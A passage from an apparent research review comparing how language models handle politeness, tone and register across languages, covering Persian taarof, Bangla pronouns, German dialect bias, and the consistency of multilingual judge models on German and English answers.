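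The five models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, the small Llama 3 8B, and Dorna, a version of Llama 3 with further training on Persian texts. The researchers used GPT-4 to judge whether each reply did what the scenario called for. They gave it a description of the expected behaviour, so the task didn't require prior knowledge of the custom. Its judgements matched human ones on 94 percent of a sample of 50 replies. Three groups of 11 people also responded to 30 of the scenarios.

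| Respondents | Correct where taarof is expected | Correct where it is out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| The five models, prompted in English | 34–42% | 76–93% |

With English prompts, the models did about as well as people who didn't know the custom. The models did worst on requests and compliments and best on gifts, perhaps because refusing a gift at first is also usual in Chinese, Japanese and Arab etiquette.

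Prompting in Persian raised scores substantially. DeepSeek V3 rose from 36.6 to 68.6 percent on the scenarios that call for taarof. GPT-4o gained 33.1 percentage points, Claude 25.2, Llama 12.8 and Dorna 11.0. The judge may have been more lenient with Persian replies, and an overall check on 50 replies isn't enough to rule this out, but leniency alone is unlikely to explain gains of over 30 points.

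In the emotion experiments, instructions in the language of the text brought no reliable gain, but here the whole scenario and the reply changed language. The models probably learned taarof from Persian conversations, and a Persian prompt has them continue one. The English prompts already set the scene in Iran, so the models evidently didn't lack information about the country. Removing the location made almost no difference to the three larger models, though Llama lost 11.7 points.

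Gohari Sadr and colleagues ran Llama's replies through Polite Guard, Intel's politeness classifier, which labelled 84.5 percent of them polite or somewhat polite. Only 41.7 percent followed the custom where it applied, so an ordinary politeness test would have missed the problem. When a coworker offered to share lunch, for example, Llama thanked them warmly and said it would love some. That reply is polite by the classifier's standard but lacks the initial refusal that the custom requires.

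Some correct replies were given for the wrong reasons. In 110 pairs of scenarios that differed only in gender, GPT-4o followed taarof 43.6 percent of the time when the other person was a woman and 30.9 percent when it was a man. It insisted on paying a woman's restaurant bill and explained that men customarily pay, but taarof requires the same insistence with a man. Non-Iranian participants gave similar reasons, so a test that scores only the action can overstate how well people or models understand the rule.

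Llama handled taarof better when given examples or training. Twelve solved examples raised its score on a set of test scenarios from 37.2 to 57.6 percent, and training on pairs of good and bad replies raised it to 79.5 percent, close to the native speakers' score. Its score on scenarios where taarof is out of place also rose, from 63.0 to 70.4 percent, so it hadn't just learned to refuse everything. GPT-4 wrote some of the training replies and also judged the results, which may make the improvement look larger than it is.

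### Three pronouns in Bangla

Bangla speakers face a choice like the German one between "du" and "Sie", but with three options. They say "apni" to elders, strangers and people in authority, "tumi" to peers, and "tui" to close friends, siblings or children. *BANGLASOCIALBENCH* (Sijan, Rifat and colleagues, 2026) contains 590 scenarios where a model must choose a pronoun based on the people's ages, the setting and the purpose of the conversation. Native speakers marked the best pronoun and, in 157 scenarios, a second acceptable one. Either counted as correct, so random guessing would be right 42.2 percent of the time overall.

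Among the twelve models tested, accuracy on all questions about address, including those on titles and kinship terms, ranged from 46.2 percent for Llama 3 8B to 81.2 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. When models chose the wrong pronoun, it was usually too polite. Several often defaulted to "apni" where native speakers preferred "tumi" or "tui". Mistakes were most common when an older person was speaking to a younger one or the setting was informal. Sijan and colleagues suggest that formal writing dominates the Bangla texts available for training.

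Excessive politeness can also do harm, because suddenly addressing a younger sibling with the formal "apni" sounds cold or sarcastic. A German model that made the same error would address a friend as "Sie". The Bangla results don't show that German models do this, and German training texts include far more informal conversation. But based on the Bangla results, researchers could test German models by varying the relationship while keeping the request the same, and counting how often the reply is too formal or too informal.

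Such a test should also allow for cases where both pronouns are fine, as between colleagues of the same age who have just met. Pronoun probabilities were available for six of the models, and five of those typically put almost all the probability on one pronoun even when the native speakers accepted two. If an English and a German judge model disagree about such a case, both may be right.

### "Quite" in Britain and America

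Even English speakers don't all share one standard. Machino, Hofer and colleagues (2025), in *Minding the Politeness Gap in Cross-cultural Communication*, gave British and American participants short scenes in which someone says, for example, "You've been very helpful", and asked how helpful the speaker had found the other person. The British participants interpreted "quite" as weaker and "very" as stronger than the Americans did. The difference for "quite" appeared mainly with negative adjectives, such as "boring".

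This could mean that the British expect people to be polite and discount what they say, or that the word itself means something else in Britain. To separate these explanations, the researchers had a second group read the same descriptions from a narrator, who has no listener to be polite to. The difference disappeared for "very" but remained for "quite". A third group rated how polite each remark was. British and American ratings were highly correlated, though they differed systematically for some words, including "quite".

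They also built a mathematical model of a speaker who chooses the wording with the highest value of

U = a × informativeness + b × kindness − cost

Informativeness is how well the wording lets a listener work out what the speaker thinks. Kindness comes from the politeness ratings, cost is the effort of adding a word, and a and b are the weights the speaker gives to informativeness and kindness. The researchers fitted this model to the interpretations and tested which parts had to differ between the countries. Letting only the weight of kindness differ did not improve the fit, but letting only the meaning of "quite" differ improved it substantially. The version in which everything differed was best by one criterion but not by another that penalises complexity more.

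The disagreement therefore seems to come more from word meanings and from how people weigh information against brevity than from different norms of politeness. With only about 40 or 50 participants per experiment, smaller differences in norms could have gone unnoticed. A comparison with German should state which country its English score comes from. Anyone translating "your talk was quite boring" into German, or rating how rude it is, should know where the writer is from. A study also shouldn't treat German speakers in Hamburg, Vienna and Zurich as one group without checking whether their judgements differ.

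### What models infer from German dialect

More than 40 percent of people in Germany speak a regional dialect, and some also write in it. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) examined what language models infer about such writers. The study used 350 Wikipedia texts in seven regional varieties, including Bavarian, Alemannic and Low German. GPT-4o translated them into standard German and a native speaker corrected the translations, so the two versions of each text differed only in variety, not in content. The instructions were in English.

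In an association task, a model saw a dialect text by one writer and the standard version by another, then assigned ten adjectives to the two writers. Five described a trait that people often ascribe to dialect speakers, such as "sloppy" and "disorganized" for carelessness, and five described the opposite. The bias score is

bias = Dt / (Dt + Do) + So / (St + So) − 1

Dt and Do count the trait adjectives and opposite adjectives that the model gave to the dialect writer, and St and So count those it gave to the standard writer. If the model gives the dialect writer four of the five "careless" adjectives and one of the five "conscientious" ones, and gives the standard writer the rest, the bias is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. A score of 0 means no association, and 1 means a perfect stereotype.

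Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.90 for "uneducated", 0.86 for "careless", 0.65 for both "closed-minded" and "temperamental", and 0.54 for "rural". GPT-5 Mini scored the maximum of 1.0 for "uneducated". All ten models in the study, including one specialised in German, showed significant bias. Within a model family, the larger version was usually more biased.

In a second task, the models wrote short profiles of the two writers and then recommended, for instance, which of them should apply for work as a psychiatrist and which as a farmworker. GPT-5 Mini had a bias of 0.91 on the education questions, which means about 95 percent of its recommendations followed the stereotype. Calling someone a dialect writer, without showing any text, usually produced a stronger bias than showing text in dialect.

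To test whether the models were simply mistaking dialect for bad spelling, Bui and colleagues replaced the dialect texts with standard German full of random errors. The bias was weaker than with real dialect for every trait except friendliness, so spelling can't be the whole explanation.

Friendliness was also the one trait on which the models departed from people. Surveys find that Germans regard Bavarian and Saxon as friendlier than standard German. In the association task, most of the significant results went the other way, and the models gave the dialect writer adjectives such as "hostile". In the decision task, the models agreed with people and treated dialect writers as the friendlier colleagues, so the same model can appear to judge a writer in opposite ways depending on how it is tested.

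Carelessness and closed-mindedness correspond to low conscientiousness and low openness, two of the Big Five. A model that estimates a writer's personality from German text may therefore be responding partly to where the writer comes from. If a company used such estimates to compare English and German customers, Bavarian messages could lower the German average for conscientiousness even if their writers were as conscientious as the other customers. Testing the model only on standard German wouldn't reveal this.

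The effect is probably weaker in practice than in the experiment. The models had to compare two versions side by side, and most of the articles were about places, so their content gave no evidence of the writer's character. When the models were allowed to answer "none" or "both", the bias shrank but remained significant for almost all traits. A model that rates one email at a time has more relevant evidence and no standard version to compare it with, so the dialect may affect its rating less.

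Agreement with native speakers is also the wrong goal for judging whether a writer is educated, because the answer doesn't depend on what readers think. Politeness does depend on native speakers' expectations, so a request that German speakers find rude is rude in German. A model that matched German annotators perfectly on education might only have learned their prejudices.

### Politeness towards the model

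Researchers have also tested whether models give better answers to polite prompts. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Respect LLMs?*, wrote instructions at eight levels of politeness in English, Chinese and Japanese and had native speakers rank them. On an English multiple-choice exam, Llama 2 70B scored 55.1 percent with the most polite instruction and 28.4 percent with the rudest. GPT-4 scored 75.8 and 76.5 percent with the same two instructions, so rudeness didn't lower its score. The best level of politeness differed between languages and models, and extreme politeness often didn't improve scores.

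In *No Universal Courtesy*, Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026) collected 22,500 answers from five newer models to prompts in English, Hindi and Spanish. The prompts, which they published as the PLUM corpus, ranged from friendly requests to insults. The type of prompt made a significant difference only in Spanish, where answers to rude challenges such as "Seriously? You don't already know ...?" scored 0.068 points higher than answers to friendly requests on a scale from 0 to 1. In English, only the earlier conversation mattered, and answers scored 0.030 points higher after polite exchanges than after impolite ones.

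The researchers see the Spanish result as a sign that models have absorbed a Spanish preference for directness. This interpretation is speculative, since no Spanish speakers judged the answers. Automatic tools scored them, including a readability formula designed for English. One of the eight measures also compares the answer with the prompt, so rewording the prompt can change the score even if the answer stays the same.

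Neither study shows how well a model recognises politeness. GPT-4 could distinguish polite instructions from rude ones perfectly and still get steady exam results, because the correct answers don't depend on the instruction's tone. Llama 2's collapse doesn't prove that it recognised the insult, since the rudest wording may have interfered with the task or triggered a refusal. Researchers could test recognition by asking a model to rank Yin and colleagues' eight instructions from rudest to most polite and comparing its ranking with the native speakers'.

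## Models grading the same answers in different languages

The politeness studies needed native speakers to decide which judgement was right. Researchers can test a judge model's consistency without them by having it grade the same answer in several languages and counting how often its verdict changes. For example, a consistent judge accepts both "the North Sea" as the answer to an English question about where the Rhine ends and "die Nordsee" as the answer to the same question in German.

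Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, ran this test on five collections of parallel data, all of which include German:

- XQuAD, questions about a passage of text;
- MGSM, school maths problems;
- WMT23, translations from English;
- WikiLingua, summaries of articles;
- XDailyDialog, everyday conversations in English, German, Italian and Chinese, where the judge decides whether the next line is right.

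The judges were GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B and Aya-Expanse-32B, which was trained specifically for multilingual use. The instructions were in English and named the language of the answer. Every answer came from the collection's answer key, so the right verdict was always "correct", or 5 on a scale from 1 to 5. Fu and Liu treated each language as a separate rater and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters.

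The reported average consistency across languages is about 0.3, but the mean over all judges and collections is lower, at 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades. On yes-or-no verdicts, GPT-4o was the most consistent, averaging 0.34, and Llama the least, averaging 0.16.

Judges' German verdicts matched their English ones more closely than their verdicts in most other languages did. On the questions about a passage, the kappa between a judge's English verdicts and its Spanish or German ones was between 0.30 and 0.61, depending on the judge and the answer format. Values for all languages on this task were mostly between 0.2 and 0.4. At the low end, the kappa between one judge's English and Telugu verdicts on maths answers was 0.002, which is chance level.

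### Low kappa, high agreement

A kappa of 0.3 sounds alarming, but it is misleading here. Since all the answers are correct, a good judge says "correct" almost every time, and kappa then attributes nearly all of the agreement to chance. On the questions about a passage, GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 97.67 percent of the answers. At that rate, its verdicts in two languages would match by chance in 0.9767² + 0.0233² ≈ 95.4 percent of cases. Its kappa of 0.14 means that they matched in about 96 percent. The same calculation works for the other judges:

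| Judge | Task | Answers accepted | Kappa | Implied agreement between two languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | questions about a passage | 97.7% | 0.14 | 96% |
| GPT-4o | questions about a passage | 92.0% | 0.37 | 91% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | questions about a passage | 79.0% | 0.07 | 69% |
| Aya-Expanse-32B | everyday conversations | 86.9% | 0.38 | 86% |
| GPT-4o | everyday conversations | 79.9% | 0.37 | 80% |
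| GPT-4o | summaries | 65.6% | 0.54 | 79% |

GPT-4o had the highest kappa in the study, 0.54 on summaries, but its verdicts still differed between two languages about one time in five. GPT-3.5-turbo's verdicts on the passage questions differed only about one time in 25. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, which also had judges grade mostly reference answers, likewise found that Fleiss' kappa fell towards zero despite substantial raw agreement.

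Llama changed its verdict in almost a third of the comparisons, although the answer was correct in both languages. Even in the conversations, where all four languages have plenty of training text, the five judges' verdicts matched in only 71 to 86 percent of cases.

### Do size and multilingual training help?

Fu and Liu found that larger models weren't reliably more consistent. They tested Qwen-2.5 in sizes from 7 to 72 billion parameters, and on translations the 14-billion version was more consistent than the largest one. They also found no clear advantage for Aya, the specialized multilingual model, although it had the highest kappa of the five judges on the everyday conversations, for both verdicts and grades. Aya differs from the other judges in size, training data and much else, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of multilingual training.

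In *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026) trained the same small models to grade answers in English, Spanish, Basque or all three. Compared with training on one language, training on all three raised the correlation with the correct scores from 0.771 to 0.785 in Spanish and from 0.724 to 0.766 in Basque, but lowered it from 0.840 to 0.793 in English. The combined training set was also three times as large, which may account for some of the gains.

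Model size also mattered when the models had no training as judges. In Basque, the correlation between Llama's scores and the correct ones rose from 0.388 with 8 billion parameters to 0.734 with 70 billion. Fu and Liu's kappa measures whether the verdict stays the same across languages, so a larger model can improve on correlation without improving on kappa.

### Consistent and wrong

Fu and Liu's test included only correct answers because, they explain, wrong answers that match across languages are hard to obtain. A judge that accepted every answer would be both perfectly consistent and 100 percent accurate on this test.

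A judge can also be right to give different verdicts in different languages. The German and Japanese translations of an English sentence may differ in quality. This may be one reason why consistency was lowest on the translations, with an average kappa of 0.13 for yes-or-no verdicts.

Requiring equal verdicts across languages is sensible for facts and arithmetic, but a close translation can change whether a reply's tone is appropriate. Suppose a bank's assistant replies to a customer, "Hi Anna, no worries, I've got you!" An American customer may like this, but many German customers would find a close translation, with "Hi Anna" and "du", too familiar. A judge that gave both versions 5 for appropriate tone would pass the consistency test and be wrong about the German one. Before the test is used for tone, someone has to establish that the two versions deserve the same score.

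### English or translated rubrics

Researchers commonly set up a judge for German answers in one of three ways. They can translate the whole prompt into German, including the instructions and rubric. They can keep the instructions and rubric in English, so that only the question and answer are in German. Or they can translate the answer into English and have the judge grade the translation.

Zubiaga and colleagues compared fully translated prompts with prompts that kept the rubric in English. For their main test set, RECON, GPT-4o wrote answers intended to merit a particular score from 1 to 5. The trained judges did better when the rubric was in English. When tested with English rubrics, judges trained on English rubrics reached a correlation of 0.73 with the intended scores, compared with 0.56 for those trained on translated rubrics. Part of that gap probably arose because a judge trained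 on Spanish rubrics, for example, had not been trained on English ones.

The advantage nearly disappeared on FLASK, a set of answers that people had scored. The correlations hardly differed, and judges trained on English rubrics gave too many 1s and 5s. When tested with English rubrics, they had an average squared error of 4.42, compared with 2.96 for judges trained on translated rubrics. These are typical errors of about 2.1 and 1.7 points on a five-point scale, so neither kind of judge was very useful. GPT-5.2, without special training, was far better, with correlations of 0.684 in English, 0.577 in Spanish and 0.606 in Basque.

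But people had scored only the English answers in FLASK, and Zubiaga and colleagues reused those scores for the machine translations. If a translation made an answer worse, a judge that correctly marked it down would look less accurate. Some of the drop from English to Spanish may therefore come from the translations.

### The best setting depends on the judge

*Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, from October 2026, compared all three settings on four judge models. The comparison covers French and Spanish but not German. Translating the whole prompt raised the average score Gemma 3 gave by 0.83 points on a five-point scale. It lowered Aya's average by 0.32 points and the two Qwen models' averages by 0.20 and 0.10. In Spanish, the effects ranged from +1.84 for Gemma to −0.91 for the smaller Qwen.

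Gemma's large gain is weaker evidence for translated rubrics than it seems. With the plain English prompt, Gemma gave strangely low scores, averaging 2.29 on question answering even though the answers were correct. Other English prompts also fixed this, so the low scores probably came from the plain prompt itself rather than from its being in English.

Agreement with human ratings is a better guide. The study includes human ratings of machine translations into African languages, and the table shows how closely each judge's scores correlated with them.

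| Setting | Aya 32B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen 32B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English instructions | 0.326 | 0.406 | 0.398 | 0.335 |
| English instructions that cast the judge as a professional translator | 0.404 | 0.423 | 0.415 | 0.366 |
| Everything translated | 0.219 | 0.455 | 0.414 | 0.356 |
| Translation into English before grading | 0.244 | 0.331 | 0.266 | 0.250 |

Three of the four judges did slightly better with translated instructions than with ordinary English ones, while Aya did much worse. Native speakers had checked only some of the translated prompts, so awkward wording may have contributed to Aya's worse results. English instructions that described the judge as a professional translator helped all four judges, and for all but Gemma they worked at least as well as translating everything. For German, it therefore makes sense to improve the English instructions before translating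 them.

A more detailed rubric does not always improve grading, though. When Fu and Liu gave GPT-4o specific rules for each grade, its kappa on the passage questions fell from 0.32 to 0.22. Its average grade rose from 4.57 to 4.67, closer to the correct 5, so part of the fall may come from how kappa is calculated when scores cluster at one end of the scale. Asking for a short explanation raised kappa with either rubric.

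Translating first and grading afterwards was the worst setting for three judges and the second worst for Aya. The judges had to translate "mentally" within the same prompt, so a separate translation program might do better. The task also put this setting at a disadvantage, because part of a translation's quality is how well it reads in the target language, which a judge can't see in an English version.

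Translating German replies into English before grading their tone turns both "du" and "Sie" into "you", so a judge that sees only the English can't tell that a reply addressed a stranger as "du". Translation may be acceptable for checking facts, but it removes much of the information needed to judge politeness.

### The language of the judge's reasoning

Many judges now write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, so the language of that reasoning can also vary. In *MR3*, Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025) trained existing models as judges on 100,000 examples in 72 languages. They varied the language of the rubric and of the reasoning, and tested the judges on m-RewardBench, a set of answer pairs translated from English into 23 languages. The judge picks the better answer in each pair, so guessing would be right half the time.

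| Judge | English rubric, English reasoning | Translated rubric, English reasoning | Translated rubric, reasoning in the same language |
|---|---|---|---|
| mR3-14B, all languages | 89.10% | 89.16% | 87.68% |
| Qwen3-14B, all languages | 88.42% | 87.57% | 82.54% |
| Qwen3-8B, all languages | 86.45% | 85.29% | 78.77% |
| Qwen3-8B, German | 88.01% | 86.70% | 83.45% |
| Qwen3-4B, German | 86.75% | 84.41% | 82.34% |

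mR3-14B is Qwen3-14B after the additional training. For both, the language of the reasoning matters more than the language of the rubric, as it did in the experiment with moral dilemmas in English and Chinese. In German, a translated rubric costs Qwen3-8B 1.3 percentage points, and reasoning in German costs another 3.3. Qwen3-14B is almost indifferent to the rubric's language in German, with 88.98 percent for an English rubric and 88.93 percent for a German one.

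Multilingual training helped most where the models were weakest. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the gap between working entirely in English and entirely in the other language shrank from 5.9 to 1.4 points. This is another reason not to conclude from Aya's results that multilingual training doesn't help judges.

Reasoning in German can still be worth a small loss of accuracy if German-speaking staff have to check the verdicts. Anugraha and colleagues asked 20 native speakers of 12 languages to rate models' reasoning on a scale from 1 to 3. In the speakers' own languages, mR3-14B's reasoning scored 2.78 for factual correctness and 2.67 for logic, while Qwen3-14B's scored 2.06 and 2.05. Several speakers preferred to read the reasoning in their own language rather than in English.

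### How often researchers check a judge in each language

A researcher can't settle these choices without comparing the judge's verdicts with those of people who speak the language. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* surveyed 33 papers and found that in 23, the researchers compared the judge with human or other trusted labels in at least one language. In eight they made no check, and in the other two, including Fu and Liu's, they tested only consistency.

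The figure of 23 is an upper limit for any single language. It includes the five-language dialogue judge described earlier, which its developers had checked only in English. Fifteen papers used a single family of models, ten of them only GPT, so they had no second judge for comparison. The survey's search ended in November 2025, and practice may have improved since.

### PRIMEAPE

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) is a newer collection of human verdicts on model answers in several languages. People translated 20 English instructions into French, Spanish, Urdu, Hindi, Norwegian Bokmål and Yoruba, and five models answered each instruction in each language. Annotators compared the answers in pairs and chose the better one, or a tie, for relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Including those from further English instructions, the collection has 2,205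 pairs, none of them in German.

PRIMEAPE shows whether a judge agrees with people in each language. It can't show whether the judge gives the same answer the same verdict in two languages, because the models wrote new answers in each language, even though the instructions are parallel.

Naturalness, for which annotators chose the more "human-like" answer, is the criterion closest to tone. It was the hardest criterion for the five best judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the twelve tested, had a macro-F1 of 40.2 on naturalness and 58.5 on relevance. On naturalness, the top five agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.47 but with the annotators at 0.24, so checking one judge against another would greatly overestimate how well either matched people.

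The judges' explanations don't reveal these errors either. In a sample of explanations for verdicts that the annotators had rejected, 87 percent pointed readers to the judge's choice and only 2 percent to the annotators' choice.

Letting several judges vote doesn't help much either. The majority verdict of the top five judges had a macro-F1 of 48.9 over all criteria, slightly below Gemini's 49.4, because they often make the same mistakes. Fu and Liu recommend a majority vote of three open models for consistency, but they compare it with the worst of the three. The vote beat the best one in only two of ten comparisons.

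There are also reasons to doubt the human labels. One annotator labelled each pair and another person reviewed the result, so Mikhailov and colleagues couldn't measure how much people disagree. The naturalness labels are ties in 95.1 percent of French cases but only 2.5 percent of Hindi ones. It seems more likely that the annotators applied the criterion differently than that nearly all the French answers were equally natural. If so, the best judge's low macro-F1 of 32.9 on French naturalness is weak evidence that it judges French poorly. The researchers warn against attributing differences between the subsets to language alone. A German version would need at least two independent raters per pair.

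### What is missing for German tone

None of these studies scores empathy or engagement separately, and they cover tone only as part of a broader judgement. The sample rubric for comparing answers in *MR3* lists "Politeness & Tone" fifth of six factors, after safety, helpfulness, relevance and conciseness. The judge gives only one overall verdict, so it could misread every informal "du" in the German answers and still score well.

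*Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* requires a translation to have "natural tone and register" for the top fluency score. Fluency scores changed the most when the researchers translated the instructions, averaging only 3.35 to 3.67, while scores for preserving the meaning changed by at most half a point. This weakly suggests that judgements of tone depend more on the rubric's language than judgements of content do, though fluency also covers grammar.

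The German results are encouraging but limited. German verdicts agree with English ones more closely than verdicts in most other languages do, and Qwen3-14B picked the better answer equally often with a German rubric and an English one. When judges graded translations in the October 2026 study, the average scores for English, French, German and Spanish were within 0.13 points of each other. These results concern correctness and general quality, not personality or sentiment, and most of the translations in these four languages were good enough to score near the top anyway.

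The case for English rubrics is also weaker for tone than for correctness. A rubric that reserves the top score for "enthusiastic and encouraging" replies may suit American customers, but it would mark down a factual German reply that Germans find friendly. FLASK and m-RewardBench couldn't reveal this problem, because their translated answers keep the labels of the English originals. On such a test, a judge that applies English expectations to German text scores higher than one that applies German expectations.

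## How the tone and advice of open-ended answers change with language

Most people describe a problem to a language model and read a few paragraphs in reply, rather than giving it a questionnaire or a rubric. To compare such replies in German and English, researchers need a scorer that applies the same standard in both languages, and the tests of judge models give little reason to assume that they have one. Two large studies avoid this problem by translating the non-English replies into English before scoring them, but then the German replies are scored in translation, unlike the English ones.

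### Six hundred questions about other people

In *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, Won and Hu collected 600 questions from an English-language advice forum, 150 each about work, friends, relationships and family. One question was how to stop a father-in-law from entering the house unannounced. They translated the questions into German and 11 other languages and gave them to eight models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and several open Gemma and Qwen models.

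Won and Hu mainly compared native-language generation, in which a model answers a German question in German, with a native-speaker persona, in which a model told that it is a native German speaker answers in English. Researchers often use the persona as a shortcut. Won and Hu also tested two mixed conditions, which help to locate the source of a difference.

In one task, the models chose between confrontation (raising the issue directly with the other person or an authority), disengagement (pulling back), and redirection (taking a less direct route, such as going through a mediator). The table shows how often they chose confrontation.

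| Condition | Language of the question | Model has to answer in | All 12 languages | German, Dutch and Swedish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English baseline | English | English | 34.1% | 34.1% |
| Round trip | English, after translation into the other language and back | English | 35.4% | 37.2% |
| Translated question only | other language | English | 30.1% | 35.1% |
| Native-language generation | other language | other language | 28.8% | 34.1% |
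| Native-speaker persona | English | English | 32.3% | 37.0% |

Across all 12 languages, native-language generation lowered confrontation from 34.1 to 28.8 percent and raised redirection from 52.0 to 57.6 percent. The persona reproduced only about a third of the drop in confrontation, and the gap varied by topic. For romantic relationships, confrontation was 5.4 percentage points more common with the persona than with native-language generation, but for work the gap was only 0.9 points.

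The paper's tables pool German with Dutch and Swedish. In this group, the confrontation rate is the same in the native languages as in English. But when the researchers translated the questions into these languages and back, the rate rose to 37.2 percent, even though the models read and answered in English. The translation must have changed the questions, perhaps by dropping a phrase that made a conflict sound milder. Leaving the translated questions in German, Dutch or Swedish lowered the rate by two to three points, so the change in the models' behaviour seems to have cancelled out the change in the questions. The two effects can be separated only roughly, because the round-trip questions had been translated twice and the others once.

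For Chinese, Japanese and Korean, the same comparison shows a drop from 33.0 to 23.0 percent, so the language itself matters much less in the Germanic group. The choice of model matters more than either. With native-language generation, Claude Opus 4.6 chose confrontation in 19.3 percent of cases and the largest Gemma model in 46.3 percent. The persona raised Claude's rate to 30.4 percent but barely changed Gemma's.

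These rates are a weak guide to tone, though, because the paper's definition of confrontation includes a friendly chat with the father-in-law. The list of options was also in English in every condition, so the "German" prompt was partly English.

### The tone of the written answers

The models also answered the questions in their own words. Won and Hu had the non-English answers translated into English, then scored all the answers with a word-counting program and with GPT-4o as judge. GPT-4o rated formality, directness, concreteness, emotional expressiveness and social attunement (attention to feelings and relationships) from 1 to 5. It also rated how much practical guidance an answer gave, such as a plan of action or a warning about consequences.

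The next table compares answers in German, Dutch and Swedish with the same models' English answers. Each figure is the difference from English, in standard deviations.

| Quality | Translated question, English answer | Native-language generation | Native-speaker persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social attunement | −0.08 | −0.37 | −0.60 |
| Emotional expressiveness | −0.03 | −0.27 | −0.49 |
| Positive tone (word count) | +0.09 | +0.01 | +0.14 |
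| Practical guidance | −0.23 | −0.54 | −0.93 |

Answers written in these languages scored lower than English ones on attunement, expressiveness and guidance. Persona answers scored lower still, although they contained more positive words. Using the persona to estimate how attentively models answer German users would overstate the drop from English by about 60 percent.

That average doesn't hold for every model. Over all 12 languages, GPT-5.5 lost 0.71 in social attunement with native-language generation but only 0.26 with the persona. Claude Opus 4.6 also lost more with native-language generation, but both losses were much smaller (0.14 and 0.10). GPT-4o, an older model, lost 0.26 with native-language generation and 0.89 with the persona. The persona shortcut can therefore understate or overstate the loss, and a researcher would have to run the German test to find out which.

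When models read a question in German, Dutch or Swedish but answered in English, they were almost as attuned as when the question was in English. Most of the loss in attunement must therefore arise when the models write in the other language or when their answers are translated back into English. The study can't separate these two causes, because no condition translates an English answer into German and back. The Reddit comments described earlier lost some of their emotion in such a round trip, so translation could account for a noticeable part of the loss.

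The German instructions may have contributed too. The paper lists "Beantworten Sie." as the German for "Respond", but "beantworten" needs an object, so the sentence is incomplete, like "Please reply to" in English. The German instruction also uses the formal "Sie", while the Italian one uses the informal form. A model might well answer a formal instruction in a more reserved tone.

The paper includes one German example, from the largest Gemma model. A man asks what to do about a wife who keeps changing plans. The answer written in German acknowledges that this is exhausting, recommends talking at a calm moment, using sentences that begin with "I", and asks what might be behind the changes. The persona's answer proposes a "confirmation window" of 24 to 48 hours, after which plans are fixed. GPT-4o gave the German answer 5 for social attunement and the persona's answer 4.

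The word-counting program scored the German answer 35 for positive tone and the persona's answer 82, although the German answer is more sympathetic. The German answer describes the man's feelings with words such as "stressed" and "unsettled", which the program presumably counts as negative. A higher score for positive tone therefore doesn't mean that an answer is kinder.

The researchers checked their comparison of personas and native-language answers in several ways. With two other wordings of the persona, 14 of 17 style differences kept the same direction. Using only the best translations, which included 390 of the 600 German questions, didn't reverse the results for confrontation or redirection in any language. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, agreed with GPT-4o on the direction of 58 of the 60 style differences in individual languages.

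However, both judges read the same English translations, so their agreement can't show what translation removed. No native speakers rated the answers in any language. Won and Hu therefore treat their results as findings about models and leave open which answers Germans or anyone else would prefer.

### Empathy in 30 languages

In *Found in Translation*, Gupta, Mehta and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's answers stay the same when the language changes. They gave 12 models the same prompts in English and 30 other languages, including German, then translated the non-English answers into English and compared each with the model's original English answer.

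The test of information used 150 factual questions. A program split each answer into claims, then checked what share of the translated answer's claims the English answer supported, and vice versa. The score combines the two shares as F1 does, so a correct answer that leaves out half the content loses points. In one example about Mendel's laws of inheritance, Llama 3 8B wrote 365 words in English but only 85 in Hindi, and the Hindi answer contained mistakes.

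For empathy, they used 100 Reddit posts from people seeking emotional support. Three classifiers checked whether an answer expressed warmth or compassion, showed an understanding of the person's situation, and asked about the person's feelings. Two answers counted as consistent only if they matched on all three points.

| Model | Information, Latin script | Information, Indian scripts | Empathy, Latin script | Empathy, Indian scripts |
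|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 0.65 | 0.18 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.41 |

The paper's tables don't list German separately. The researchers include it among the 12 languages in Latin script and, although it is Germanic, in the "Romance" group with French and Spanish, where GPT-4o scored 0.88 for empathy. If German is typical of these groups, GPT-4o's German answers had a different combination of the three qualities from its English ones about one time in seven or eight. For Llama, this happened in almost half of its answers.

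Gupta and colleagues don't report how often two English answers to the same post would match, so the figure of 0.86 is hard to interpret. Models vary their answers from one attempt to the next, so some mismatches would occur in English too. The classifiers also make mistakes. They were right in 87, 87 and 96 percent of test cases, and if their errors were independent, all three would be right about a single answer only 73 percent of the time.

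Routine phrases can push the score the other way. Suppose a model expresses sympathy in 95 percent of its answers, shows understanding in 95 percent and asks about feelings in 5 percent, regardless of the post or language. Two answers then match on each point with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, and on all three with probability 0.905³ ≈ 0.74. This model would look more consistent than Gemini only because it gives everyone much the same answer.

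The information scores are easier to interpret. When the researchers translated Llama's English answers into ten languages and back, the results scored 0.86 to 0.94 against the originals. GPT-4o's 0.73 is well below that, so translation errors can't be the main reason its answers contain different facts. Native speakers of those ten languages, which don't include German, also rated the translations 4.26 out of 5 on average for preserving information. The researchers didn't check whether the translations preserved empathy, because they thought this would require people with therapeutic training in each language.

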